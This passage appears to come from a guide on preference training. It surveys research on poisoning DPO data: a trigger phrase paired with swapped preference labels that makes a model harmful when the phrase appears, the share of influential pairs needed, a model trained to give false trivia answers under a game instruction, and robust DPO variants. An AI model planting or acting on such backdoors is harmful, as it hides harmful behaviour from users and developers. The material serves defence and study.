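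Including reasoning in the training examples may help a little. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that presented this as a game. When that instruction reappeared in tests, the model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time if the examples contained only final answers and 3.1% if they also contained reasoning traces.

A developer who knows what a model was trained on can rewrite test questions in the style of each earlier dataset. Someone who downloads the finished model usually cannot, because they don't know what those datasets contained. If one of them was about fish, for example, they may never think to test the model with questions that mention fish.

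### Flipped and planted pairs

Mislabeled training pairs can build a weakness into the learned preference from the start. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, using about 42,500 preference pairs on harmlessness. They added a secret phrase to some prompts and swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on the answers, so that DPO would teach the model to be harmful whenever the phrase appeared. They chose these pairs either at random or by using a model trained on the clean data to find the most influential ones.

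The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for a Llama 2 7B model's answers to prompts with the phrase, after five passes through the data.

| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Influential pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

With a secret phrase, poisoning about 212 well-chosen pairs, or 0.5% of the data, had as much effect as poisoning 4% chosen at random. Poisoning was much harder without the phrase. Flipping the labels on 25% of the pairs, chosen for influence, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. A lower β made the model more vulnerable to the phrase, so following Sahoo and colleagues' advice to avoid a high β could make this kind of poisoning easier.

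*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that larger models are not inherently more resistant to poisoning and often generalise the poisoned behaviour more strongly. *PoisonBench* (2024) can be used to test for this problem by planting an unwanted feature in some chosen answers only during preference training.

For balanced and fanatical pairs, scattered mistakes by honest raters would probably do limited harm, but consistent political bias is more worrying. If a few raters always accepted hatred of landowners but labelled everything else correctly, the word "landowners" could work much like the secret phrase. An overall accuracy of 99.5% would not rule this out, because it still allows 50 wrong labels in a dataset of 10,000 pairs. Developers should check the labels separately for each target group and ideology.

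### What robust versions of DPO recover

Several versions of DPO try to limit the damage from wrong labels. One, explained in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assumes that each label has the same known probability ε of being wrong. If *L* is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labelled and *L*′ is the loss with the labels swapped, then:

robust loss = [(1 − ε)*L* − ε*L*′] / (1 − 2ε)

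In the earlier worked example, the margin is 1.7 and the loss is 0.168, or 1.868 with the labels swapped. If 10% of labels are wrong, the robust loss is −0.045 for a correctly labelled pair and 2.080 for a mislabelled one. The average over nine correct labels and one wrong one is 0.168, the same as with perfect labels. At an ε of 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels then carry no information.

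Under the correction's formula, the gradient from a pair never fades completely as the margin grows, unlike in ordinary DPO, so long training could make likelihood displacement worse.

Robust methods can recover much of the quality that DPO loses when preference labels are flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares models based on Qwen2.5-1.5B with one trained by DPO on clean labels, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. After two passes through the data, ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 50.0% with clean labels to 34.5% when the most labels were flipped. A robust variant called PLC-DPO stayed at about 54% at every level of flipping. But after a single pass, PLC-DPO fell from 48.5% to 32.6%, so its robustness also depended on how long training lasted.

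The assumption that errors are random fits politics poorly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate probability of error for each pair. In its tests, its method, FA-DPO, beat the other robust versions. Ordinary DPO and SimPO deteriorated fastest as more labels were flipped. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tested errors that depended on the length of the answers, and its method, GAPO, ranked new pairs more accurately than other robust methods. The natural next step would be to test errors that depend on which group an answer attacks.

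*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to remove the pairs with the most influence on training or give them less weight. Removal helps most when an attacker has targeted those pairs. In a fanaticism dataset, though, some of the most influential pairs might be the rare ones in which the fanatic is calm and polite and the balanced answer is blunt. Dropping them could bring back the shortcuts they were included to prevent, so people should read the flagged pairs before removing any.
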